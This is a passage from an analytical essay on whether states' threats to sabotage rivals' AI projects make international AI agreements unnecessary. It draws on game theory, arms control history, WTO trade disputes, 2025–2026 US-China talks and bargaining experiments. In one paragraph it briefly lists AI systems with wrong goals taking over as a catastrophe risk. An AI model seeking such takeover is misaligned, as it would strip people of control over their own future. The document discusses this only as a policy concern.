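| States threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two researchers who favor a halt made these ratings by judgment, without calculation. But they give a fairly persuasive reason to expect some danger of losing control to remain. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither would seek a decisive advantage, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher accept that a state might also sabotage a rival's project because it feared the AI itself. But a government that doubts AI could escape control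 has no reason to risk a war over a rival's carelessness.

This changes the calculation above. Suppose 12 of the 20 units of harm would come from B using AI to dominate A, and 8 from accidents. A's threats prevent 90 percent of the first kind but only 25 percent of the second, which leaves 1.2 + 6 = 7.2 units. An agreement that places a burden of 3 units on A is then well worth signing, even though the threats have almost ended the danger of domination. If A's government thinks accidents would do it only 1 unit of harm, the total left is 1.2 + 0.75 = 1.95, and it refuses. So two governments equally capable of sabotage may disagree about a treaty because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

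Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would not serve any state's interests. They recommend cooperation and, more tentatively, carefully designed deterrence. In their account, people who favor racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state can influence its rival's choice through deterrence or cooperation. For example, if the threat of sabotage cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, the game would become a trust dilemma, and both states could develop AI more slowly.

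They also list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems with the wrong goals might take over, people might use obedient systems to seize power, or a state might start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions might together cause society to collapse. Competition might also lead people to hand over power to AI systems gradually, even if each system did what its users wanted. A standoff that slowed automated research would give people more time to deal with the first two dangers, but it could make war more likely. It would probably do little about smaller disruptions or a gradual handover, since ordinary commercial AI could cause both without crossing anyone's red line.

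Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some of these catastrophes could happen long after the first AGI. Restraint might therefore have to last for decades, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja require MAIM to hold only for some years.

### Keeping the standoff stable

A threat restrains a rival only if the state making it can act in time. Barnett and Scher describe this in terms of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Suppose state B needs two months to notice that state A has started a secret project and two more to disable it. B can stop A if A's breakout time is six months, but will be too late if better AI systems cut it to three, even though B's spies and cyberweapons are as good as before.

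B could watch A more closely, or both states could lengthen their breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories. Barnett and Scher compare the dismantling to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships. As an example of better monitoring, they cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly reconnaissance planes over one another's territory. They warn that states might even have to delete AI systems that could automate research, and that it would be difficult to prove they had done so.

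These measures are mostly agreements. Barnett and Scher write that a standoff with enough of them would resemble the monitored restrictions they favor. They would like states to agree early to avoid secret projects, perhaps by tracking AI chips or banning data centers in bunkers and on submarines. If states waited, each might suspect the other of hiding a project that no later inspection could rule out.

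The threat of sabotage could also weaken over time. Each attack may show the victim a weakness to repair, so Barnett and Scher ask whether states would eventually run out of ways to attack. Their examples of past sabotage include Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear program during the Second World War and American cyber operations against the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with its attackers, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States, so these cases don't show that a great power would sabotage an equal in peacetime. North Korea also went on to build nuclear weapons.

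This is a serious problem for the idea that threats can replace agreements for long. But it does not show that states in a standoff would want an agreement that limits AI research. They might agree only to terms that keep their threats working, such as a ban on underground data centers.

### What a state gives up by signing

The substitution argument also assumes that an agreement is more burdensome than a standoff. Inspections are a burden, but a standoff requires constant spying and, under MAIM, leaves a state's own projects exposed to sabotage. A light agreement may be much less burdensome. For instance, telling a rival about a serious AI accident requires no inspectors.

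A standoff already takes away some of the freedom that a state would give up by signing. If B will destroy any fully automated research project, A cannot pursue one successfully whether it signs or not. By signing a ban, A gives up only the chance to start later, after finding a way to protect its project. If A puts that chance at 10 percent and would gain 30 from the project, the chance is worth 3. It would be worth close to nothing to a state that expects its project to remain vulnerable.

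A state with better prospects of escaping the standoff therefore has more reason to refuse an agreement, and its rival can see this. If state A keeps refusing a limit that appears to have no downside for it, state B may conclude that A expects to become safe from sabotage, and B may attack before that happens. A's refusal can therefore weaken the standoff, which was supposed to make an agreement unnecessary.

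### Risky work below the red line

Even a perfectly reliable threat deters only the acts that would trigger it. In his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that if both sides are sure neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the highest level of violence can produce instability below it.

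A common example is the Kargil conflict of 1999. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to take them back but did not send its ground forces across the line. Pakistan's commanders may have expected nuclear weapons to keep India's response limited, and the weapons probably did help keep the war small.

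Statistical studies disagree about how general this pattern is. In 2009, Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war with each other but more likely to have lower-level clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reexamined the question in 2015 with different methods and found that shared nuclear status had no significant effect on either. There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals that the results depend heavily on how researchers treat a handful of cases.

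The logic applies to AI even if nobody has settled the nuclear question. Suppose the red line forbids fully automated AI research. A and B could each let AI systems do nearly all of the research while a few people approve the results without understanding them. Each could also shorten its safety tests. If each is confident that the other will not start a conflict over these steps, the standoff does nothing to discourage them, and competition would push both toward the line.

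The danger could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this kind of work gives each state a 4 percent chance of a disastrous accident each year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of the two states has an accident is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. If an agreement on safety tests reduced each state's annual risk to 1 percent, the ten-year chance would fall to about 18 percent. In that case, a standoff could prevent every violation of its red line and still leave most of the danger in place.

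B could move its red line to cover less advanced research. But the less dangerous the work, the harder it is to believe that B would risk a conflict to stop it. An agreement can cover modest risks more easily, since governments can promise to run tests or report accidents without threatening to attack anyone who doesn't.

### Nuclear arms control

In the early Cold War, rivals found it harder to agree on nuclear weapons before both sides had them than afterward. If the capacity to retaliate simply replaced agreements, they should have found it easier before.

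In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls afterward. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

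The lack of a Soviet bomb may have been an obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its program while the United States still had its weapons. If the Americans had then broken their promise to disarm, the Soviets could not have responded in kind. This is the kind of commitment problem that comes with unequal power, and a Soviet capacity to retaliate might have eased it.

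The plan's failure has other good explanations. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, before any plan existed, and he may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. His government was extremely secretive and would have resisted inspectors even if the two sides had been equal. Losing the veto would have left it exposed to an American majority at the UN. The Soviet army could also threaten Western Europe, so the country was not defenseless. The plan's failure shows that a one-sided nuclear threat was not enough to produce an agreement, but it does not show that a mutual threat would have produced one.

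The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other when they signed two agreements in 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile defense sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites, without inspectors on the ground, and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites.

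The ABM Treaty is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a standoff makes agreements unnecessary, because the treaty's purpose was to preserve the standoff. The threat of retaliation discouraged a nuclear attack but could not prevent the costly competition between defenses and missiles that McNamara had feared.

Other conditions besides mutual vulnerability had also changed since 1946. Satellites had made it possible to count missile launchers. Missile defenses were expensive and might not have worked, and the American program had barely survived a tied Senate vote in 1969. The Soviet Union wanted recognition as an equal and feared that the United States would grow closer to China. Nixon's officials also argued that the American missile defense program gave the Soviets a reason to negotiate. If they were right, the useful threat was to build defenses rather than to retaliate with nuclear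 weapons.

SALT I also fits the substitution argument in that it limited little. Both countries could still put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew considerably during the 1970s. Two states that felt protected by their ability to retaliate may have seen little need for stricter limits. But the United States was also ahead in multiple warheads and did not want to give up its lead, and neither country could count the warheads inside a missile by satellite.

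A later treaty makes it harder to blame the standoff for light agreements. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and they let inspectors visit each other's bases to check. They were as vulnerable to each other as they had been in 1972. The main difference was that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce tensions and military spending and was willing to admit inspectors. Mutual vulnerability was compatible with both light and intrusive agreements, so it cannot explain why the countries chose one or the other.

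### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons offer better evidence for substitution. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but let states make and store it. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined on the condition that the ban would not bind them against an enemy that used gas first. The protocol therefore worked largely as a promise not to use gas first, with retaliation in kind as the penalty. States that relied on this threat had a reason to keep their stocks, and they did not agree to a full ban for almost seventy years.

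The threat of chemical retaliation seems to have worked where both sides could carry it out. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas and did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it against China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. None of the victims had a comparable chemical arsenal when the attacks began. A standoff may therefore seem sufficient to the states in it while giving other states no protection. Countries without advanced AI or the means to sabotage it could be similarly exposed.

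Restraint in Europe has other possible explanations besides fear of retaliation. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) emphasizes the habits of military organizations, which had not made gas part of their usual way of fighting. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) argues that chemical weapons had acquired a special stigma. But if stigma alone had been enough, Italy and Japan should have held back too. Both used gas against people who could not respond in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation explains at least some of the restraint in Europe.

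Negotiators in Geneva spent much of the 1980s on a treaty that would ban making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. The United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined, and it reserved the right to retaliate. Other countries objected that this would create two classes of members. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands. He promised that once the treaty took effect, the United States would never use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It requires members to destroy their stocks and lets international inspectors check their chemical plants.

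The option to retaliate in kind had been an obstacle to a full ban on chemical weapons, and the ban followed soon after the United States gave up that option. This appears to fit the substitution argument, but several other obstacles disappeared around the same time. The Soviet Union had accepted short-notice inspections in 1987, and the Cold War was ending. In 1985, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the aging American stockpile, so Bush gave up weapons of declining value. The war against Iraq in early 1991 had made the spread of chemical weapons seem more dangerous than the loss of an American arsenal.

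The United States also kept other ways to retaliate. Before the fighting began, Bush had warned Iraq of a severe response if it used chemical weapons, and his forces could deliver one without gas. So a particular weapon can take the place of a treaty, but stronger means of retaliation make that weapon easier to give up. By analogy, a state might agree never to sabotage AI projects if it could answer a violation with sanctions or military force, but it would find that promise much harder to make if it had no other response.

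### The trade truce between the United States and China

The best recent example of two leading AI powers retaliating against each other is the trade dispute between the United States and China. Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) recounts how, after Trump began his second term in 2025, the two countries raised tariffs against each other until some American duties reached 145 percent. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets in products from cars to missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. The United States controlled much of the technology for making advanced chips and had limited what China could buy.

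In the fall of 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of October, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the rule on subsidiaries and lowered some tariffs. American limits on the most advanced chips stayed in place.

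This supports the argument that mutual retaliation encourages agreement. Each side had shown that it could do serious harm, so failure to agree had become worse for both. But both sides had already carried out many of their threats, so this was not the kind of standoff the substitution argument describes. It was closer to a race with sabotage, the no-agreement outcome in the earlier example that gave each side the most to gain from a deal. Pressure from investors and farmers may also have mattered, and both leaders wanted a successful summit.

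The truce also dealt mostly with the means of retaliation. Each side agreed to suspend its measures against the other but kept the ability to resume them. In September 2026, they extended the truce by only two months. It is now due to end on January 10, 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit"). The United States says China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths. By late November, Washington was reportedly planning new tariffs on China and other trading partners. Mutual leverage has so far produced a series of short pauses, and either side can carry out its threats when a pause ends.

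American leverage over chips may also be weakening. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. The next day, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping certain licensed AI chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own chips. The United States would gain little by threatening to withhold chips if China no longer wants them, or if it has already withheld them and its negotiators are unwilling to offer them back.

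### The talks on AI

The two governments have discussed AI through the same channel as tariffs. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Sharing a channel could help, because negotiators can trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but the AI talks could also suffer if the trade truce breaks down.

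Days later, the governments announced further dialogue and the incident channel, with slightly different timetables. The American statement put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one put it in November, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins"), on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date. Neither government is known to have announced any results from that session or confirmed that it took place.

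The leaders made some progress when they met in Shenzhen the week before. Bessent said in an interview afterward that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. On November 20, Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

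Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks before the Shenzhen meeting, described the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them avoid an accidental conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar step in 1963, when they set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed the SALT I arms control agreement nine years later. Modest terms can come before stricter ones, but nine years would be a long wait in AI development.

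Two powerful states have accepted terms that demand little of them and leave them free to compete, which is about what one would expect from the substitution argument. Yet their leaders have not explained their reluctance by saying that threats already keep them safe. In September, Trump said he was hesitant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. These are the reasons of a government that hopes to stay ahead in a race, and they would apply even if neither country could sabotage the other's AI.

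There is also no public evidence that the two countries deter each other from advanced AI research by threatening sabotage. Both are still pursuing such research openly. Their talks therefore cannot show whether a working standoff would make them less willing to sign an agreement.

It is also unclear whether mutual leverage led the two governments to negotiate. The truce gave them a channel and a reason to keep talking, but fear of AI was also growing. In the weeks before the September announcement, prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation. By November, Trump was under pressure over a series of technology outages, and he replaced the White House's cyber director. If these worries were decisive, the governments moved closer because of a danger that neither could remove by threatening the other.

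Other countries have an interest in what the two powers decide. China's foreign ministry said in September that it was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A UN agreement could include states that have no means of retaliating against either power. China is behind in chips, and negotiating through the UN would also give it more partners, so the proposal may reflect its bargaining position as much as concern for those states.

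The understanding on military AI would be hard for either side to enforce. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments have not settled which operations count as major or how much a human must do. An officer who approves an AI system's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy one government but not the other. The United States and China have many ways to punish each other, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a violation and be able to detect one.

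## Retaliation as a means of enforcing an agreement

Two states that sign a limit on automated AI research must still decide repeatedly whether to comply. No court can force them to, so compliance depends on each state's own reasons. One reason is fear of how the other would respond if it discovered a breach. The theory of repeated games gives a condition under which that fear is enough to keep both states in compliance.

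### When keeping an agreement pays

If A and B play a prisoner's dilemma only once, both cheat, but when they play it repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. The simplest response is permanent punishment, called a grim trigger, in which each state complies until it discovers a breach and then never complies again.

Suppose A gets R in each period it complies and a larger payoff, T, in each period it cheats, but B discovers the cheating after k periods. The agreement then ends, and A gets P, which is less than R, in every later period. As in Rubinstein's bargaining model, a payoff in the next period is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away is worth d².

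By cheating, A gains T − R in each period before discovery and loses R − P in each period afterward. The periods after discovery carry a share dᵏ of the total weight, and the earlier ones carry the rest. A therefore complies if

dᵏ(R − P) ≥ (1 − dᵏ)(T − R),

which simplifies to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose the limit is worth 10 to A, or 14 if A cheats, and inspections impose no burden. The payoffs after a breakdown come from the earlier example with three no-agreement outcomes.

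| If the agreement breaks down | P | Smallest d that keeps A honest if B detects cheating after one period | Smallest d if detection takes three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race and sabotage each other | 1 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Both race | 4 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Standoff | 8 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Retaliation helps enforce the agreement only if it makes a breakdown worse. A has a lot to lose by cheating if it expects a breakdown to lead to a race with sabotage. If it expects a tolerable standoff instead, it loses only 2 per period after its cheating is discovered, so it will comply only if it cares much more about the future. Expecting a tolerable standoff therefore gives A less reason to keep an agreement, as well as less reason to sign one.

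Burdensome inspections can still help. Suppose they reduce A's payoff by 3 while the agreement lasts, whether or not A cheats, but cut the time to detection from three periods to one. If a breakdown leads to a race, the smallest sufficient d falls from 0.74 to 0.57. If it leads to a standoff, the inspections undermine the agreement, because A gets 7 from complying and would get 8 from a breakdown.

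The weight d reflects both a state's patience and the chance that the two states will still be dealing with each other on the same terms. Suppose each period is a year and d is 0.9. If breakdown means a race, A will comply even if cheating could stay hidden for more than eight years. If it means a standoff, the limit is just under four years. But if A thinks there is an even chance each year that someone will build superintelligence and make the agreement irrelevant, d can be no higher than 0.5. The limits then fall to about 16 months for a race and seven months for a standoff, so even a patient government may cheat if it expects to stay undetected for longer than that.

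Fearon derives the same condition in his 1998 article, using continuous time instead of separate periods. He adds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because a state that bargains for a larger share gives its rival more reason to cheat. Suppose A gets 12 from compliance and B gets 8, instead of 10 each, and the two race if the agreement breaks down. If cheating is detected after one period, A will comply when its d is at least 0.20, but B's d must be at least 0.60.

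### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Permanent punishment also hurts the punisher. After B catches A cheating, both would do better to restore the agreement and get 10 each than to race forever and get 4 each. If A expects B to forgive the cheating, the threat deters A much less. In the table, the threat of mutual sabotage is a stronger deterrent, but B would have even more reason not to carry it out.

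In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies this problem in a model of a pause in frontier AI development. One state leads and the other follows. If either discovers that the other has secretly resumed development, it can resume too or keep waiting. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, resuming is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat to resume is credible.

That changes when a race is very dangerous. In another version, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The leader's threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race safe enough.

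Katzke and Futerman instead expect danger to make strong enforcement unnecessary. If cheating is worth less to A than complying (T is below R), A will comply without any threat of punishment. But this holds only if the danger deters the potential cheater. In Gan's model, one state advancing alone is less dangerous than two racing, so a state may be willing to cheat even though its rival would be afraid to cheat in return.

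Punishers may also hold back because they fear counter-punishment or prefer to repair the relationship. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could keep chatting with their partner declined to punish in 67.9 percent of cases. Punishment by a group can also fail. Drezner found that joint economic sanctions fail because private companies evade them or governments stop applying them, rather than because governments cannot agree on them. A group of states that punished a violation by withholding AI chips could have the same problem.

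### Mistaken punishment

B may also punish A for something A did not do. Suppose B has a 2 percent chance each month of mistaking an ordinary project for a violation. If punishment is permanent, the agreement has only about a 30 percent chance of surviving five years, even if A never cheats.

A more forgiving rule is tit for tat, in which each state does whatever the other did in the previous period. But a single mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. If B wrongly believes that A cheated in January, B retaliates in February, A retaliates in March, and they keep taking turns until one of them breaks the pattern.

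The states could also punish a violation for a fixed time and then restore the agreement. If the punishment is one period of racing, A gains 4 now and loses 6 in the next period, so the threat works if d is at least 0.67. The threat of permanent racing requires a d of only 0.40. One period of standoff would never be enough, because A would lose only 2. Two states that care enough about the future can therefore use a short period of racing as punishment, which limits the damage from mistakes.

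### When cheating wins a permanent lead

The calculations so far assume that B can still punish A after discovering the breach. In his 1998 article, Fearon notes that tit for tat may fail when current actions change the future balance of power, because the victim's retaliation may no longer work. A state that cheated on an AI limit might gain enough power to make retaliation ineffective before anyone noticed the breach.

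Suppose a permanent lead is worth 30 per period to A, and cheating has some chance of winning it before B can respond. If cheating fails, the agreement breaks down as before. Even if A cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, it will cheat if its chance of winning the lead is above 23 percent and failure leads to a race. The threshold is 31 percent if failure leads to a race with sabotage, and 9 percent if it leads to a standoff. Above these thresholds, caring more about the future no longer keeps A from cheating, because the lead would also last into the future.

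Verification helps identify whom to punish. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that it can also make an AI agreement more stable by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. If B discovers a breach early, it can respond while the two are still close in capability.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time the leader may have to detect a breach and respond. In Gan's model, both states keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can progress faster. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap in AI capability stays the same throughout.

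Gan's example shows how this can end an agreement. Compliance is worth 2.5 to each state before monitoring costs, successful cheating is worth 3.2, and cheating that the other side catches in time is worth 1.0. A state therefore complies if its chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. As the time to respond shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the states gain from the agreement. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but the states would never sign it if monitoring were twice as expensive.

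The two sides' similarity also matters. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, at the start of the pause it can catch up in only 4.4 months. That would make an agreement impossible at the original cost of monitoring. Two evenly matched states would have the least time to respond to a breach, even though they may have the most to gain from a truce.

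Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In the same model, a follower that overtakes the leader during a three-year pause still loses the race to the most advanced AI, because the leader moves faster once it restarts. If only that final result mattered, the follower's breach would not be decisive. The 32 percent chance of detection leaves a 68 percent chance that an attempt would succeed. A government that feared the consequences might insist on much stronger monitoring, even if a 32 percent chance of detection were enough to make cheating unprofitable.

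### Easier to enforce but harder to negotiate

Caring more about the future usually makes an agreement easier to keep, but in Fearon's 1998 model it also makes states bargain harder. The two states in the model prefer different deals, and both hold out until one gives in.

The more patient the two sides are, the more they value better terms and the less they mind a year's delay, so both hold out longer. If they expected any deal to collapse at once, they would have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms.

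Fearon gives an example in which each state gets 1 per year under its preferred deal, gets 0 under the other state's preferred deal, and loses 5 per year without a deal. If both discount the future by 10 percent a year and do not settle immediately, they take an average of one year to agree. If they discount it by 5 percent, the average rises to two years.

By the same formula, if sabotage during the negotiations raises each side's annual loss from 5 to 10, the average delay at a 10 percent discount rate falls from one year to six months. If a standoff reduces the loss to 1, the delay rises to five years. In these models, therefore, damaging retaliation speeds up agreement and strengthens enforcement, while a standoff with small losses delays agreement and weakens enforcement.

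These delays come from the least efficient outcomes of Fearon's model, so the states may settle sooner. They might also compromise if they could choose among many deals instead of two. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory does not establish whether patience would still cause delay in that case.

He sees an example of holding out in the early Cold War. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Dulles accepted an expensive arms race because he expected better terms later. A government that expects its lead in AI chips to weaken a rival over time could also hold out for better terms.

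The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was easier to enforce. Each side could detect the other's nuclear tests in the atmosphere and resume its own in response. The two governments had spent years discussing a ban on all tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Fearon warns that existing treaties make enforcement look easier than it is, because states negotiate seriously mainly over terms they expect to be able to enforce. The good record of these treaties is therefore weak evidence that states could enforce a limit on AI research that nobody yet knows how to check.

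### Evidence from trade disputes

International trade agreements are one way to test whether the threat of retaliation makes governments comply. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments promise to keep their tariffs below agreed limits and not to replace them with other barriers. If a government breaks one of these promises, called concessions, a trading partner can file a complaint and ask a panel to rule on it.

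If the losing government does not comply, the complainant may receive permission to withdraw concessions of its own, usually by raising tariffs. *The Credibility Imperative* (Nzelibe) explains that this response must be equivalent to the harm the complainant suffered. *The Economics of Permissible WTO Retaliation* (Bown and Ruta, 2008) describes how arbitrators use economics to set the limit. The system is a controlled form of retaliation in kind, because an outside body decides whether there was a breach and how large the response may be. This reduces the risk of an endless cycle of retaliation.

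The punishment is fairly mild, however. *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal, 2025) explains that WTO remedies are meant to change future conduct and do not compensate the victim for past harm. A government can therefore keep what it gained during the dispute. In the compliance condition, k may be several years and P only slightly worse than R. This may help explain why the threat of retaliation does not prevent violations altogether, a puzzle that Bown (2002) raised in *The Economics of Trade Disputes, the GATT's Article XXIII*.

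*On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (Bown, 2004) tested whether the threat of retaliation influences what governments do once a dispute has begun. Bown studied 174 disputes that began and ended between 1973 and 1998, all about excessive protection against imports. He measured compliance by how much the defendant's imports of the disputed product from the complainant grew between the year before the dispute and three years after it ended.

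Bown measured a complainant's capacity to retaliate by the share of the defendant's exports it bought, because a complainant that buys more of them can do more damage. The average share was 12 percent. He also controlled for economic growth, the two countries' other trade and, in his fuller models, the defendant, the product and the type of trade barrier.

In those fuller models, each additional percentage point of the defendant's exports that went to the complainant was associated with 2.3 to 3.0 percent more growth in the disputed imports. A complainant that bought 22 percent of the defendant's exports instead of 12 percent could expect those imports to be roughly 30 percent higher. Bown found no significant difference between American complainants and others, or between disputes under GATT and the WTO, but his estimates of these differences were imprecise.

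He also asked whether governments complied to avoid the embarrassment of an adverse ruling. In his simpler models, rulings in favor of complainants other than the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada were associated with more imports, but the association was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for the type of trade barrier. He concluded that power, including the threat of retaliation, did more to produce compliance than legal procedure did. In another article on disputes brought by developing countries, Bown (2004) found that retaliation threats influenced the outcomes.

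This is good evidence that the capacity to retaliate predicts compliance, but it is less clear that fear of retaliation caused it. A defendant might comply to protect its wider relationship with a major customer. Imports are also an imperfect measure of compliance because, as Bown points out, a defendant may buy more from a powerful complainant and less from other countries without opening its market overall. Because he studied only violations that led to disputes, his results do not show how many violations the threat of retaliation prevented.

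Governments comply with the vast majority of WTO rulings, according to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025), and authorized retaliation is rare. This could be because the threat of retaliation works and so rarely needs to be carried out. Fearon's point about selection could also explain it, since governments may have promised only what they were willing to do.

Retaliation sometimes fails. Kohler (2004), in *The WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, discusses disputes between the United States and the European Union in which a government kept violating the rules despite authorized retaliation. Most of these disputes probably damaged both economies. Nzelibe argues that retaliation may still be the best enforcement available, even though most commentators consider it perverse to defend free trade by raising tariffs.

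Retaliation is easier to use in trade than in AI for two reasons. Exporters usually notice a new barrier quickly, whereas a state can conduct AI research in secret. A government that wins a trade dispute after three years can still retaliate, because a few years of lost sales rarely change the balance of power between two countries. Bown's findings therefore apply best to AI terms that resemble trade rules, such as access to chips or a duty to report incidents, where a breach would not give the violator a permanent lead.

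## What experiments and simulations find

Bown's trade data could not show whether fear of retaliation caused governments to comply. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who is able to hurt whom and keep everything else the same. But their participants usually bargain over small sums and don't answer to voters or generals. Simulations give players more realistic roles, but researchers have much less control over the conditions.

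### The trucking game

Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss ran the best-known experiment on threats in bargaining and published it in 1960 as "The Effect of Threat Upon Interpersonal Bargaining". Pairs of women who worked for a telephone company played the owners of two trucking firms, Acme and Bolt. On each trip, they drove across the same map in opposite directions. A trip paid 60 cents, minus 1 cent for every second it took. The shortest road narrowed to a single lane in the middle, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. Each player also had a longer private road, but taking it meant losing at least 10 cents. The players could earn the most together by taking turns going first on the short road.

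Some players could also close a gate across the short road, which blocked the other truck. Deutsch and Krauss had 16 pairs play without gates, 16 with a gate for Acme only, and 16 with a gate for each player. They told the players to earn as much as they could for themselves, regardless of how the other player did. The players could not talk, and the money was imaginary. The table shows the average result after 20 trips.

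| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +$1.22 | +$0.81 | +$2.03 |
| Acme only | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| Both players | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

Two players could have limited their joint loss to about $4 by staying on their private roads. Pairs in which both players had gates lost more than twice that because they spent so much time blocking each other. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) points out that both players did better when only one of them had a gate than when both did. Bolt did $1.82 worse when it also had a gate than when only Acme had one.

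Pairs with two gates had the most to gain from taking turns, much like the two states in the earlier example that faced a race with sabotage. Yet *The Face of Bargaining*, which reports on a game of this kind, found that players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could threaten, and somewhat less when only one could. This result is a problem for the argument that threats encourage agreement by making failure worse. It also differs from Nash's 1953 model, in which equal threats leave the deal unchanged.

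Deutsch and Krauss thought that pride tends to make people answer a threat with one of their own, even when yielding would leave them better off, because giving in makes them look weak to themselves and to others. Governments, which also have domestic opponents to face, may react the same way.

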